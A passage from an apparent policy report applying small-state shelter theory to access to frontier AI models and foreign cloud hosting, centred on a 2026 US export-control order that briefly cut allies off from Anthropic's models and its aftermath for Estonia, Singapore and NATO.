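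Thorhallsson and Steinsson write that small states will give up far more sovereignty than large ones for the goods they lack, because their survival and prosperity depend on those goods. They also believe that small states leave or change arrangements that stop benefiting them. The theory therefore predicts that a small state will accept an AI supplier's conditions, such as security rules or a ban on Chinese equipment, as long as it gains more than it gives up.

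A fair test of this has to measure the gain before observing whether the state stays. With AI, much of the gain is the frontier premium, which is how much more useful the best models are than open-weight or other cheap alternatives. Suppose the premium is worth €10 million a year to a government. The theory predicts that the government will sign a contract whose conditions, including the risk of losing access, cost it up to €10 million a year. Once it has built its software around the model, switching might cost it the equivalent of €5 million a year. It will then put up with conditions that cost up to €15 million a year, which it would not have accepted at the start.

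So a government that stays may be benefiting, or it may be stuck. In *Programmable Sovereignty* (2026), the economist Alicia García-Herrero and the management scholar Soumitra Dutta argue that moving is very expensive. They say a country can switch its trade contracts to another currency fairly cheaply but cannot quickly replace the models, cloud services and chips behind its hospitals, courts and tax offices. If they are right, small states will stay in bad arrangements for years even if their governments calculate exactly as shelter theorists suppose.

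Better evidence against the prediction would be a state that kept accepting burdensome conditions even though it could easily switch to an equally good substitute. A state that gave up a large advantage to escape light conditions, perhaps for reasons of national identity, would also count against it.

### Organisations and single patrons

Shelter theorists expect small states to gain more from organisations with rules than from a single patron, partly because large members find it harder to withdraw their help. Thorhallsson and Steinsson add that an organisation's staff provide research and information about other governments' intentions that a small foreign ministry would struggle to gather itself. The theory therefore predicts that a small state will do better on AI through an organisation such as the EU than through a private understanding with Washington.

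No international organisation trains frontier models. The EU can write rules, fine companies and pool computing power, but it has no substitute to give Estonia if an American model becomes unavailable. An organisation can use its rules to hold a large state to its commitments only if that state is a member, and the United States belongs to NATO but not to the EU.

The United States does belong to other forums. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* urges Washington to work with the G7 and the international network of safety institutes instead of taking its allies by surprise. But no small state belongs to the G7, and neither body obliges a member to supply anything. The prediction is plausible for rules, testing and bargaining, but much less so for access to the models.

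Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) offers a rival forecast that can help test the theory. It suggests that different countries will receive different versions of the same American systems, and it expects Japan, Britain, Australia and a few European states to negotiate for better models, shorter delays and firmer guarantees. If Washington gives such terms to its closest allies individually while the EU as a bloc gets nothing, the theory's prediction is wrong. The prediction would gain support if Malta, an EU member, obtained terms that Singapore could not.

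### Shelter and ordinary trade

Shelter can help before, during or after a crisis, and an AI supplier could in principle help a ministry at all three stages of a cyberattack. It could pass on warnings and repair weaknesses beforehand, guarantee service during the attack, and help rebuild the ministry's systems afterwards. A supplier that did only everyday work, and could withdraw as soon as a crisis threatened, would be offering ordinary trade rather than shelter.

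This standard is stricter than any the theorists state. Thorhallsson describes both Nordic help and EEA membership as "partial shelter", although neither was enough for Iceland in 2008. But without the stricter standard, any useful purchase from abroad could count as shelter, and the concept would explain very little.

The standard also predicts that states with guarantees will withstand an attack or a loss of service better than states with only a commercial contract. If both groups did equally well, the guarantees would have added nothing. The comparison would have to allow for domestic buffers, the reserves and institutions with which a state absorbs a shock unaided. For example, a ministry that can go back to paper for two weeks needs less from its supplier. *A theory of shelter* lists domestic buffers alongside alliances and shelter as things small states rely on.

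### Legal independence and freedom of choice

The fifth prediction is that a small state that imports its AI will keep its laws, borders and UN seat but have fewer real options. It might hesitate to tax its supplier, buy from a Chinese competitor or criticise the supplier's government. This prediction follows from David Vital's observation that a state gives up some freedom of choice in return for protection.

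Iceland's dispute with the United States over whaling suggests that the loss need not be complete. From 2004 the United States restricted official visits to Iceland because of its commercial whaling, and in 2014 it left Iceland out of an ocean conference that 90 states attended. Iceland was still able to keep its whaling policy. Its government said the measures had very little effect, but a high-ranking Icelandic diplomat told Thorhallsson that they had seriously damaged the relationship.

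The prediction would be wrong if states that relied heavily on American AI taxed, regulated and chose suppliers as freely as similar states that relied on it less. It would also be wrong if they lost their legal independence, for instance by giving a foreign government formal authority over their ministries. The absence of open pressure would prove little, as with Denmark's military missions.

### The company in between

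Shelter theory describes a relationship between a small state and a protector. With AI there is usually a company between them, and this is one of two places where the theory fits badly. An Estonian ministry that uses OpenAI's models needs the company to provide the service and the American government to allow it. The ministry's contract binds only the company, and America's promise to defend Estonia does not oblige OpenAI to serve the ministry.

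The US government and American AI companies often want different things. Chicago Policy Review describes American control over the developers as indirect and incomplete. The government can restrict their chips, attach conditions to licences and award them contracts, but they are private firms that need customers worldwide. Private investors put nearly $286 billion into American AI companies in 2025, while the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google are worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total.

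An AI company that wants foreign customers has a reason to lobby against restrictions on serving them, so it may be a small state's best ally in Washington. But the same company may also raise its prices, retire a model or refuse a use it considers dangerous, so a ministry can lose access to its AI even if no government has decided to cut it off.

Shelter theory already includes private money in economic shelter, since it counts foreign investment. But a company that hosts a model can change or withdraw it at any time, while a factory's owner cannot easily take back what the factory has already produced. For AI, whether the company will keep supplying the service and whether its government will let it are therefore separate questions.

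### A crisis that the protector causes

Shelter theory also fits poorly in its account of where crises come from. In most of the theorists' cases, the danger came from markets, enemies or the small state's own mistakes, and the protector either helped or did not. In June 2026 the protector caused the crisis by issuing an order that cut off its allies. CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that a measure meant to stop attackers hurt cyber defenders.

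Abandonment is the literature's nearest concept to a protector causing harm, but it only means that the protector fails to help. The Cod Wars are a partial precedent, since Britain was Iceland's NATO ally as well as its opponent, but Iceland could look to the United States for support. A small state that loses access to an American model because of a US government order has no stronger ally to turn to.

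Dependence on foreign AI also differs from military protection in that the benefit and the harm from losing it grow together. The more work a ministry gives to a foreign model, the more it suffers if it loses access. By contrast, NATO air patrols do not usually make Iceland more likely to be attacked.

The theory can accommodate this risk as another cost of shelter. Governments then have to estimate the risk, but according to Chicago Policy Review, middle powers had simply come to expect leading American technology to remain available. If so, many of them probably overrated their shelter. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments might now conclude that they should not build their future on American AI. Shelter theorists would expect that reaction only where governments now judge that the risk outweighs the frontier premium.

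### Control of the hubs

Other theories of international relations deal better with some of these difficulties. In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) study how states turn economic networks into weapons. Companies that build such networks tend to route traffic through a few hubs, since newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections and large operators are cheaper. Farrell and Newman argue that a state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state also needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's operators.

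"Weaponized Interdependence" examines two networks, SWIFT and the internet. SWIFT, a cooperative of banks based near Brussels, carries payment instructions, and by 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. The United States and its allies could monitor SWIFT and exclude countries from it, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could obtain data from the large companies without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off.

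For frontier models, American officials found such an institution in export-control law. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority for the June order plausible, although the facts were still unclear. Farrell and Newman's theory explains this well. Americans already held the models, and the government gained a chokepoint by applying an existing law to them.

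Farrell and Newman's theory also accounts for the company between the small state and the great power, because private companies run most of the hubs it describes. It differs from shelter theory mainly on what a small state gains from loyalty. Shelter theorists expect the state to get help in return for what it gives up. Farrell and Newman hold that allies have a say when a hub lies partly under their own jurisdiction, as with SWIFT. Estonia has no authority over any company that trains frontier models, so on this view its loyalty would not protect it.

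Weaponised interdependence does not fit perfectly either. Farrell and Newman focus mostly on coercion, in which a state uses its position to change what others do, but the June order made no demand on the governments that lost access. It is also debatable whether a model is a hub. Banks join SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a ministry gains little when other ministries choose the same model. AI is concentrated mainly because training is expensive. Farrell and Newman exclude goods that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure, and AI would come closer to that description if open-weight models caught up.

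### Authority in exchange for order

Wivel and Ingebritsen explain that shelter theory assumes anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states, so each must look after itself. The political scientist David Lake disputes this assumption. In his *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2011), a dominant state provides order and security, and subordinate states accept its authority and comply with its wishes in return. These bargains range from modern alliances to colonial rule, depending on how much sovereignty the weaker state hands over.

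Using data on many countries, Lake (2007) found in *Escape from the State of Nature* that states in hierarchical relationships spent significantly less on defence, relative to GDP, than states outside them. They seem to have traded some sovereignty for protection. If AI works the same way, close American allies should spend less on their own models and computing power than similar countries without close ties to the United States. Nobody seems to have tested this. Rich allies might spend more simply because they can afford to, so a test would have to compare countries of similar wealth.

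Thorhallsson and Steinsson agree with Lake that the rules dominant states enforce are biased in their own favour but still spare small states some of the worst effects of anarchy. Shelter theorists think a protector's broken promise changes the small state's calculation about one arrangement, while Lake thinks it also damages the protector's right to be obeyed. If Washington cut off an ally's AI without good reason, the ally might therefore become less willing to follow it on Chinese chips or sanctions. Chicago Policy Review similarly argues that the United States cannot create a hierarchy of allies by decree, and that allies will accept one only while American models are much better than the alternatives and the terms are credible.

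### Hedging between powers

A state hedges by keeping useful ties with rival powers so that it does not have to depend fully on either. Ku's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *State Capacity and Strategic Feasibility under Algorithmic Geopolitics*, applies this idea to digital technology in Taiwan, Singapore and Estonia. It defines digital sovereignty as the ability to keep governing while depending on foreign technology, and hedging as a way of managing that dependence. Taiwan's options depend on its position as a producer, while Singapore compensates through governance and Estonia relies on institutions.

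Shelter and hedging overlap in practice. Thorhallsson advises small states to develop some basic expertise at home, look for other protectors and avoid ruling out alternatives, because a protector may withdraw in a crisis. Timing is the best way to tell the two strategies apart. A hedging government pays for a second option while the first still works well, whereas one that only seeks shelter takes the best offer and looks elsewhere when it fails, as Iceland did after American forces left in 2006.

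Hedging is expensive for a small administration, which has to staff and secure two systems. It may also annoy the main protector. And some states have little choice of partner. Taiwan banned its public agencies from using the Chinese AI service DeepSeek in 2025, in an order that Ku cites. Chicago Policy Review warns that turning to Chinese AI would make Europe more dependent on China than it now is on the United States. That danger is smaller if a ministry runs Chinese open-weight models itself.

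The theories make different predictions about a small state that loses access to an American model:

| Theory | During the cut-off | Afterwards | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter theory | The protector gives its partners notice, exemptions or help | The small state stays if it still gains overall, and otherwise changes or leaves the arrangement | Partners get no better treatment than anyone else, or stay although an equally good substitute is cheap to adopt |
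| Weaponised interdependence | The United States can exclude allies as easily as rivals | Washington uses the threat of another cut-off to win concessions | The order proves unenforceable, or the threat wins nothing |
| Lake's hierarchy | Allies comply if they believe the order serves common security | If they do not believe it, they follow American wishes less on other matters too | An unjustified cut-off leaves their compliance unchanged |
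| Hedging | The small state switches to an alternative it has already prepared | It spreads its dependence further | It has prepared nothing, although it could have afforded to |

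## Political shelter: who grants access to frontier models and who can withdraw it

Small states have long looked to allies for troops, air patrols and diplomatic backing. In 2026 governments also began asking for access to AI models, because the best ones had become good enough at finding software weaknesses to matter for national defence. An American company chose who could use the model they most wanted, and in June the American government overruled it.

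### Why access became a security matter

Almost all software contains mistakes that an intruder can exploit, and finding them used to take experts a long time. A model that finds them quickly helps whoever has it first, whether to repair the software or to break in. Governments began to worry in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, judged that the model could carry out cyberattacks that would take human professionals days, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in an American government test the model found weaknesses in classified US systems within hours. According to the privacy association IAPP, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury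 secretary met American banks to discuss how attackers might use it.

Singapore had to prepare for Anthropic's new model, Mythos, without being able to examine it. On 15 April its Cyber Security Agency urged organisations to install software updates, require more than a password at login and remove unnecessary access rights, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Cybersecurity alert in Spore as Claude maker Anthropic tests new AI model*. The country's financial regulator called in the heads of the main banks. Tech Wire Asia reports that Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said the government had no access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did. Officials were trying to learn what the model could do by working with partners that had access.

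The precautions were sensible, and any competent administration could take them without foreign help, but Singapore depended on others to learn how urgent they were. Thorhallsson and Steinsson include information among the things small states seek from larger partners, and in this case the information was about a commercial product.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in widely used software. It did not put the model on general sale. Most of the organisations were American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. By 2 June 2026, when Anthropic published *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Until shortly before then, the British institute was the only known user outside the United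 States.

The June announcement added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start. Anthropic did not name the countries, but the Financial Times obtained 14 names from a person familiar with the matter: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea.

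New Zealand and Switzerland have fewer than 10 million people, and Sweden and Belgium count as small if the cut-off is 15 million. Iceland, Estonia, Malta, Luxembourg and Singapore are not among the 14 named countries. At least two countries remain unnamed, so one or two of these five may have been included. All five could have been included only if "more than 15" meant 19 or more.

Anthropic looked for organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to distribute a scarce and dangerous tool, but it puts small states at a disadvantage. An attack on software used only by Estonians would affect far fewer people, even if the country depended on it.

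A small country does much better if it hosts something the rest of the world needs. Belgium is probably an example, because the payment network SWIFT and the securities depository Euroclear are both based there and both joined the programme. Long would call this intrinsic power. Other small states cannot easily copy it, because it came from institutions that Belgium had attracted decades earlier for other reasons.

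Countries outside the programme still benefited. When a partner repairs a widely used browser or operating system, an Estonian ministry that installs the update becomes safer without using the model. This is help before a crisis, one of the three stages at which shelter can operate. But it reaches everybody who uses the software, including America's rivals, and small states give up nothing in return. It also doesn't cover software that an Estonian agency wrote for itself.

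### Who chose the partners

Anthropic writes that it expanded the programme after working closely for several weeks with existing partners, the security industry and the US government. It apparently decided at least some of the admissions itself. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that the company decided to admit the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and told the European Commission over a weekend. EU officials had gone to San Francisco the week before to discuss joining.

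The Indian government and Indian technology firms had also reportedly talked to US officials about testing Mythos, according to Business Today. Politico reported, in an article summarised by Stanciuc, that the United States decides which allies get the most advanced AI. The accounts are compatible if Anthropic selected the partners and the US government could object. In that case, a small foreign ministry would have needed to persuade Anthropic to approve its application and the US government not to object.

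NATO also received an invitation, according to the Financial Times. This modestly supports the prediction that small states do better through organisations. Estonia and Luxembourg belong to both NATO and the EU, Malta to the EU and Iceland to NATO, so all four had some connection to the programme that they probably could not have obtained alone. Singapore belongs to neither. But an invitation did not guarantee immediate access. On 1 July the European Commission said that ENISA's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, 2026), and the agency got the model only later.

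### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, was for the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for Glasswing partners working on cyber defence. The British institute and the US government helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials had learned of a reported way round Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic considered the problem minor. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

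Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Its older models kept working. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*.

Lutnick lifted the licence requirement in stages. On 26 June he exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) describes the partners as more than 100 American companies and institutions. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

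| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launched both models | The public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce barred foreigners and Anthropic shut both models down | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted listed partners | No customers | Selected US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the licence requirement | No customers until the next day | Selected US organisations |
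| 1 July | Anthropic reopened Fable 5 | The public, worldwide | Selected US organisations, while other partners waited |

In return, Anthropic promised the American government that it would look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also offers American officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and computing power for government research. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic said it hoped its collaboration with Washington might become a template for global coordination, but its specific commitments were to the US government.

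### The limits on GPT-5.6

A ministry that had lost access to Fable 5 could still use OpenAI's models, but only the older ones. On 26 June, the day some American institutions regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners.

Accounts differ on who chose the partners for OpenAI's limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release to partners the government approved, and calls this the first such request before a launch. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees there would be 20 partners and the government was approving customers individually. But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* states only that the company limited the preview at the government's request and "shared" the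 partners' participation with the government.

Sharing a list of customers is a much weaker step than asking permission for each one. Altman's memo, if the press reported it accurately, is probably the better evidence, since he was telling his own staff how the release would work. In public, OpenAI had reason to emphasise that it was acting by choice. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its position as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

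OpenAI was legally free to refuse. A presidential order of 2 June had asked for a voluntary scheme under which developers could show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. But Commerce had just stopped a competitor's models, so OpenAI knew what a refusal might lead to. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told a congressional committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026).

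None of these accounts mentions a rule about nationality. But for a small state outside the group, the limits had the same effect as a ban, and the state had even less to contest because the government had issued no order. OpenAI objected to making such limits permanent and named "global partners" among those who would lose out. The limits did not last long. By 18 July, in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison was treating GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, as serious competition for Fable 5.

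### A private letter to one company

The letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which the US Department of Commerce can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for exports that did not previously require one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it give Commerce this authority. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China. Commerce does not publish the letters, and they often precede a public rule.

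Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

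The second provision concerns named adversaries, but the letter covered all foreigners. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for this. The letter applied even to foreigners inside the United States, because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person as an export wherever that person is, which lawyers call a "deemed export". An Estonian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office was therefore in the same position as a user in Tallinn or Beijing.

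The letter also stretched the meaning of "export". An official who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not the model itself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Lutnick wrote as though Commerce already had this power. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority plausible, Mayer Brown was more doubtful, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. Even a successful challenge would have rested on American law. The NATO treaty gave allies no right to the model, because it does not oblige members to supply technology to one another.

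Lutnick could have exempted named organisations in allied countries at the start, as he exempted American ones two weeks later. Exempting whole nationalities would have achieved less, because Anthropic could not distinguish Estonian users from Russian ones quickly enough to apply the rule. Officials may also have feared that a hostile group would open an account in a friendly country. The Next Web mentions reports, based on anonymous sources, of concern about a group linked to China. A ban on all foreigners avoided both problems but also cut off allies.

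When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review the application. Kessler told the committee that "is informed" letters do not need these departments' formal approval and that the June 2026 letter had no interagency review. The departments that manage America's alliances therefore had no guaranteed chance to object. Iceland could argue against the closure of the American base before it happened, whereas a small state in June 2026 would have had to learn of a private letter within hours and find someone in Washington with the power to change it.

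### What an alliance was worth

The prediction in the previous section was that small states with guarantees would withstand a loss of service better than those with only a commercial contract. There is no sign that any small state had a guarantee of access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so the events of June 2026 can't be used to test this fully. They can be used to test a weaker version, that a military alliance with the United States brought notice, an exemption or earlier restoration.

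There is no public sign of advance notice. The order took effect at once, and even the company that had to carry it out had only a letter without details and some verbal evidence of the safeguard problem. Foreign politicians sounded surprised. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Britain is not a small state, but it is among America's closest allies, and its own institute had helped to test the model. If Britain got no special treatment, Estonia could hardly have expected any.

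The exemptions of 26 June did not follow alliances either. They covered listed organisations and their foreign employees, according to the letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). An Estonian programmer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5 again, but the cyber defenders of Estonia, a treaty ally of the United States, could not.

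Restoration followed a similar pattern, with no visible advantage for NATO members. Fable 5 came back on the same day for users in Estonia, a NATO member; Malta, which is neutral; and Singapore, which works closely with the American armed forces but has no mutual-defence treaty with the United States. Mythos 5 returned first to American institutions, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners when the ban ended.

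The weaker version of the prediction therefore fails. By the standard set earlier, small states were buying Fable 5 through ordinary trade. A government cannot infer from a secure military alliance that its access to AI is also secure. This does not refute shelter theory, which does not claim that protection in one area extends to another. Of the rival theories, weaponised interdependence best predicted what happened during the cut-off, since the United States excluded allies as easily as adversaries.

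The episode was closer to a demonstration that abandonment could happen than to abandonment itself. The United States withdrew something its allies had come to rely on, but abandonment also requires that help fail when the small state needs it, and no ally is known to have been under serious attack in those 18 days.

### The Ankara summit and the small states' replies

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Fable 5 returned. According to the American research institute FPRI (2026), their declaration reaffirmed Article 5, the promise to treat an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. American military shelter therefore remained formally in place for Estonia and Iceland days after the United States had shut them out of two AI models. Access to AI was a subject for informal talks, and Stanciuc expected it to barely come up in the summit's official business.

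Before the summit, Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, told Politico that AI was fundamentally changing the threats NATO faced and that the alliance had to adapt. She argued that allies could have every capability their adversaries had if they moved first. She does not mention the June order in the remarks that Stanciuc quotes. Estonia may have considered the matter closed, or, as a country on Russia's border, it may have seen no advantage in complaining to its main protector just before a summit. As with Denmark's military missions, an outside observer could not tell which explanation was right.

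Singapore answered more directly because a member of parliament, Kenneth Tiong, asked how the government would protect access to frontier models from further American restrictions, and how far behind the frontier it would be acceptable for Singapore to fall. In a written reply of 7 July, the digital ministry, MDDI (2026), said frontier models help with particular tasks such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but these make up a small share of demand. It expected export controls and geopolitics to continue to affect access, advised being "realistic" and promised to keep using several providers. It did not say how large a lag would be acceptable.

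This answer is a hedge by a government with little hope of influencing the decision. Using several providers gives limited protection if all of them are American, as the OpenAI episode had just shown. But the government was candid in treating future restrictions as normal, and it did not criticize the United States.

The sharpest criticism came mostly from politicians who did not have to deal with Washington as ministers. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe and the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau made similar points. The European Commission, which has more bargaining power than any small state, said only that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Cyber Security News.

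By November, researchers in Estonia were asking for more than better access. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Tallinn defence institute ICDS, argues that European allies must be able to use AI in defence, especially advanced models, without the United States. It also urges them to build a complete European AI industry, which is far beyond what Estonia could do alone. Its concern extends beyond the June order to American military AI policy in general, which it says now favours speed over the safeguards NATO had agreed on.

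In the same month, OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI, and NATO operators built AI agents with the company's help during an exercise (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*). Shelter theorists expect organisations to bring this kind of help, and small members stood to gain skills and protection they could not have bought alone. But the US Commerce Department could presumably send OpenAI the same kind of letter it sent Anthropic. NATO's access would be much closer to shelter if the American government had also promised not to interrupt it.

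### How much the June order proves

The order was aimed at foreigners, and once Commerce began to make exceptions, American organisations came first. Americans also lost the models for two weeks, which a defender of American shelter could cite as equal treatment, but this happened because Anthropic could not separate its users. Reddie suggests that the company may also have had a political purpose in shutting everybody out.

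Small states may have been lucky that Anthropic could not check nationality. American firms had also lost the models, so they had reason to press for a quick solution, and foreigners benefited from that pressure. If developers learn to verify nationality reliably, the next order could exclude only foreigners, and fewer American customers would complain alongside them. Better identity checks would also make it easier to exempt allies, so the effect of such checks depends on what Washington wants.

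The older models kept working, and Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short a time for a ministry to have built much around it. Foreign users lost the extra capability of a frontier model for less than three weeks, and if Singapore's ministry is right, most of their work did not need it. The June 2026 cut-off is therefore poor evidence of how much harm a cut-off can do, particularly a longer one. Cybersecurity is the main exception to the view that older models are enough, since a defender using one may face an attacker using a newer model.

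The order may also have protected allies. If criminals or hostile states could have misused Fable 5, they might have attacked Tallinn as readily as New York. In Lake's theory, subordinate states accept commands that they believe serve common security. But allies would have needed evidence that this order did, and the government published neither the order nor its reasons when the ban began, as Just Security noted. Anthropic later tested less capable models, which had stayed on the market throughout, and found that they could do what had worried the government.

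The quick reversal is the best point in Washington's favour, since it suggests that officials will correct a mistake when enough people object. Its terms are less reassuring, because Lutnick settled them with Anthropic and there is no sign that any allied government took part. He lifted the requirement for two models but did not promise not to impose it on the next one. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but when a congressman asked about proactive rulemaking, he replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

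## Economic shelter: cloud hosting, chips and foreign jurisdiction

Frontier models are a small part of the computing that a ministry rents from abroad. It also rents storage for tax records, servers for public websites and, increasingly, the chips that run AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell all of this by the hour. A small state that buys it gets a kind of economic shelter because it can use machines that its home market could not pay for. It also leaves its files with a company that is subject to a foreign government's authority.

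### What a foreign cloud is worth

Renting cloud computing saves money mainly because customers share the chips. Suppose a tax office needs 200 AI chips for the four weeks a year when it checks returns, and ten for the other 48. If a chip costs €30,000, buying 200 costs €6 million before electricity and staff. If the office can rent a chip for €3 an hour, the busy weeks cost about €400,000 and the rest of the year about €240,000, so five years of renting costs about €3.2 million. An office that kept all 200 chips busy all year would pay about €5.3 million a year in rent and should buy its own. A large country can share its own chips among enough agencies that they are rarely idle, which is much harder for a country the size of Malta.

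The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that most countries cannot pay for all the computing their economies will need. A major donor to the institute founded Oracle, which sells cloud computing, but few analysts would dispute the claim.

Cloud companies also offer better security than most small agencies can manage. Thindberg's *Geopolitical uncertainty and the cloud* draws on the work of Norway's National Security Authority, which staged attacks on Norwegian networks for three years and found that outdated and unsupported systems were among the most persistent weaknesses. In 2020 the authority judged that the cloud's benefits outweigh its drawbacks for most organisations, and that customers' own configuration mistakes cause most cloud incidents. In 2026 it also warned about Norway's dependence on a few foreign providers. Even if each agency is right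 to choose Google, their combined choices may leave the country too dependent on one company.

A foreign cloud also keeps copies of a state's records out of reach of missiles. Russia attacked Ukrainian government data centres at the start of its 2022 invasion, and Ukraine kept services going partly by moving data abroad. Because this help came in a crisis, it was shelter even by the strict standard proposed earlier. But as the Tony Blair Institute points out, much of it came through emergency deals with technology companies. Ukraine had few guarantees beforehand and depended on the companies' willingness to help.

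A small state that hosts data centres gains foreign investment, but the centres need few workers once built and use a lot of electricity. In Ireland, they consumed 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024.

### The outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025 Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, had an outage that lasted about 15 hours. Two copies of a program that maintained the internet address of a database in northern Virginia interfered with each other and left the address blank. Software that relied on the database, including many of Amazon's own services, could no longer find it. Engineers restored the address within three hours, but the disruption had spread to other systems, which took until the afternoon to recover.

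The fault affected customers far from Virginia, including Britain's tax authority and several British banks. Some functions that Amazon offers worldwide, such as changing who can log in, depended on the Virginia site. Customers who kept their data in Europe were therefore only partly protected.

A second American supplier would have helped, since Microsoft and Google kept running. But maintaining two systems is expensive, so a small administration may do better with a cheaper domestic buffer, such as a reduced service on its own machines. The outage does not show that governments should run everything themselves, since their own systems can fail too. A month earlier, a fire in a South Korean government data centre disrupted hundreds of public services and destroyed files that had no copy elsewhere.

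### Five ways to host a government's data

A government that worries about foreign control can change where the machines are, who holds the encryption keys, who operates the system or who owns it, and each change solves a different problem.

| Arrangement | Who can read the data | Who can be ordered to disclose it | Who can stop the service | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary foreign cloud | The provider, if it holds the keys or processes the data | The provider, under its home country's law and the law where the machines are | The provider, its home government and the host country | Everything |
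| Local data centre run by a foreign company | The provider, as before | The provider, under foreign and local law | The provider, its home government and the local government | Software, updates, spare parts and expert support |
| Foreign cloud with customer-held keys | The customer, and the provider only during processing | The customer, under local law; the provider could hand over only scrambled files | The provider and its home government; the customer, by withdrawing the keys | Everything except the keys |
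| Foreign software run by a local operator, or disconnected from the supplier | The local operator | The local operator, mainly under local law | The operator at once; the software's owner, by ending the licence or withholding updates | Updates, licences and spare parts |
| National operation on imported chips | The national operator | The national operator, under local law | The national operator | New chips, spare parts and the software that controls the chips |

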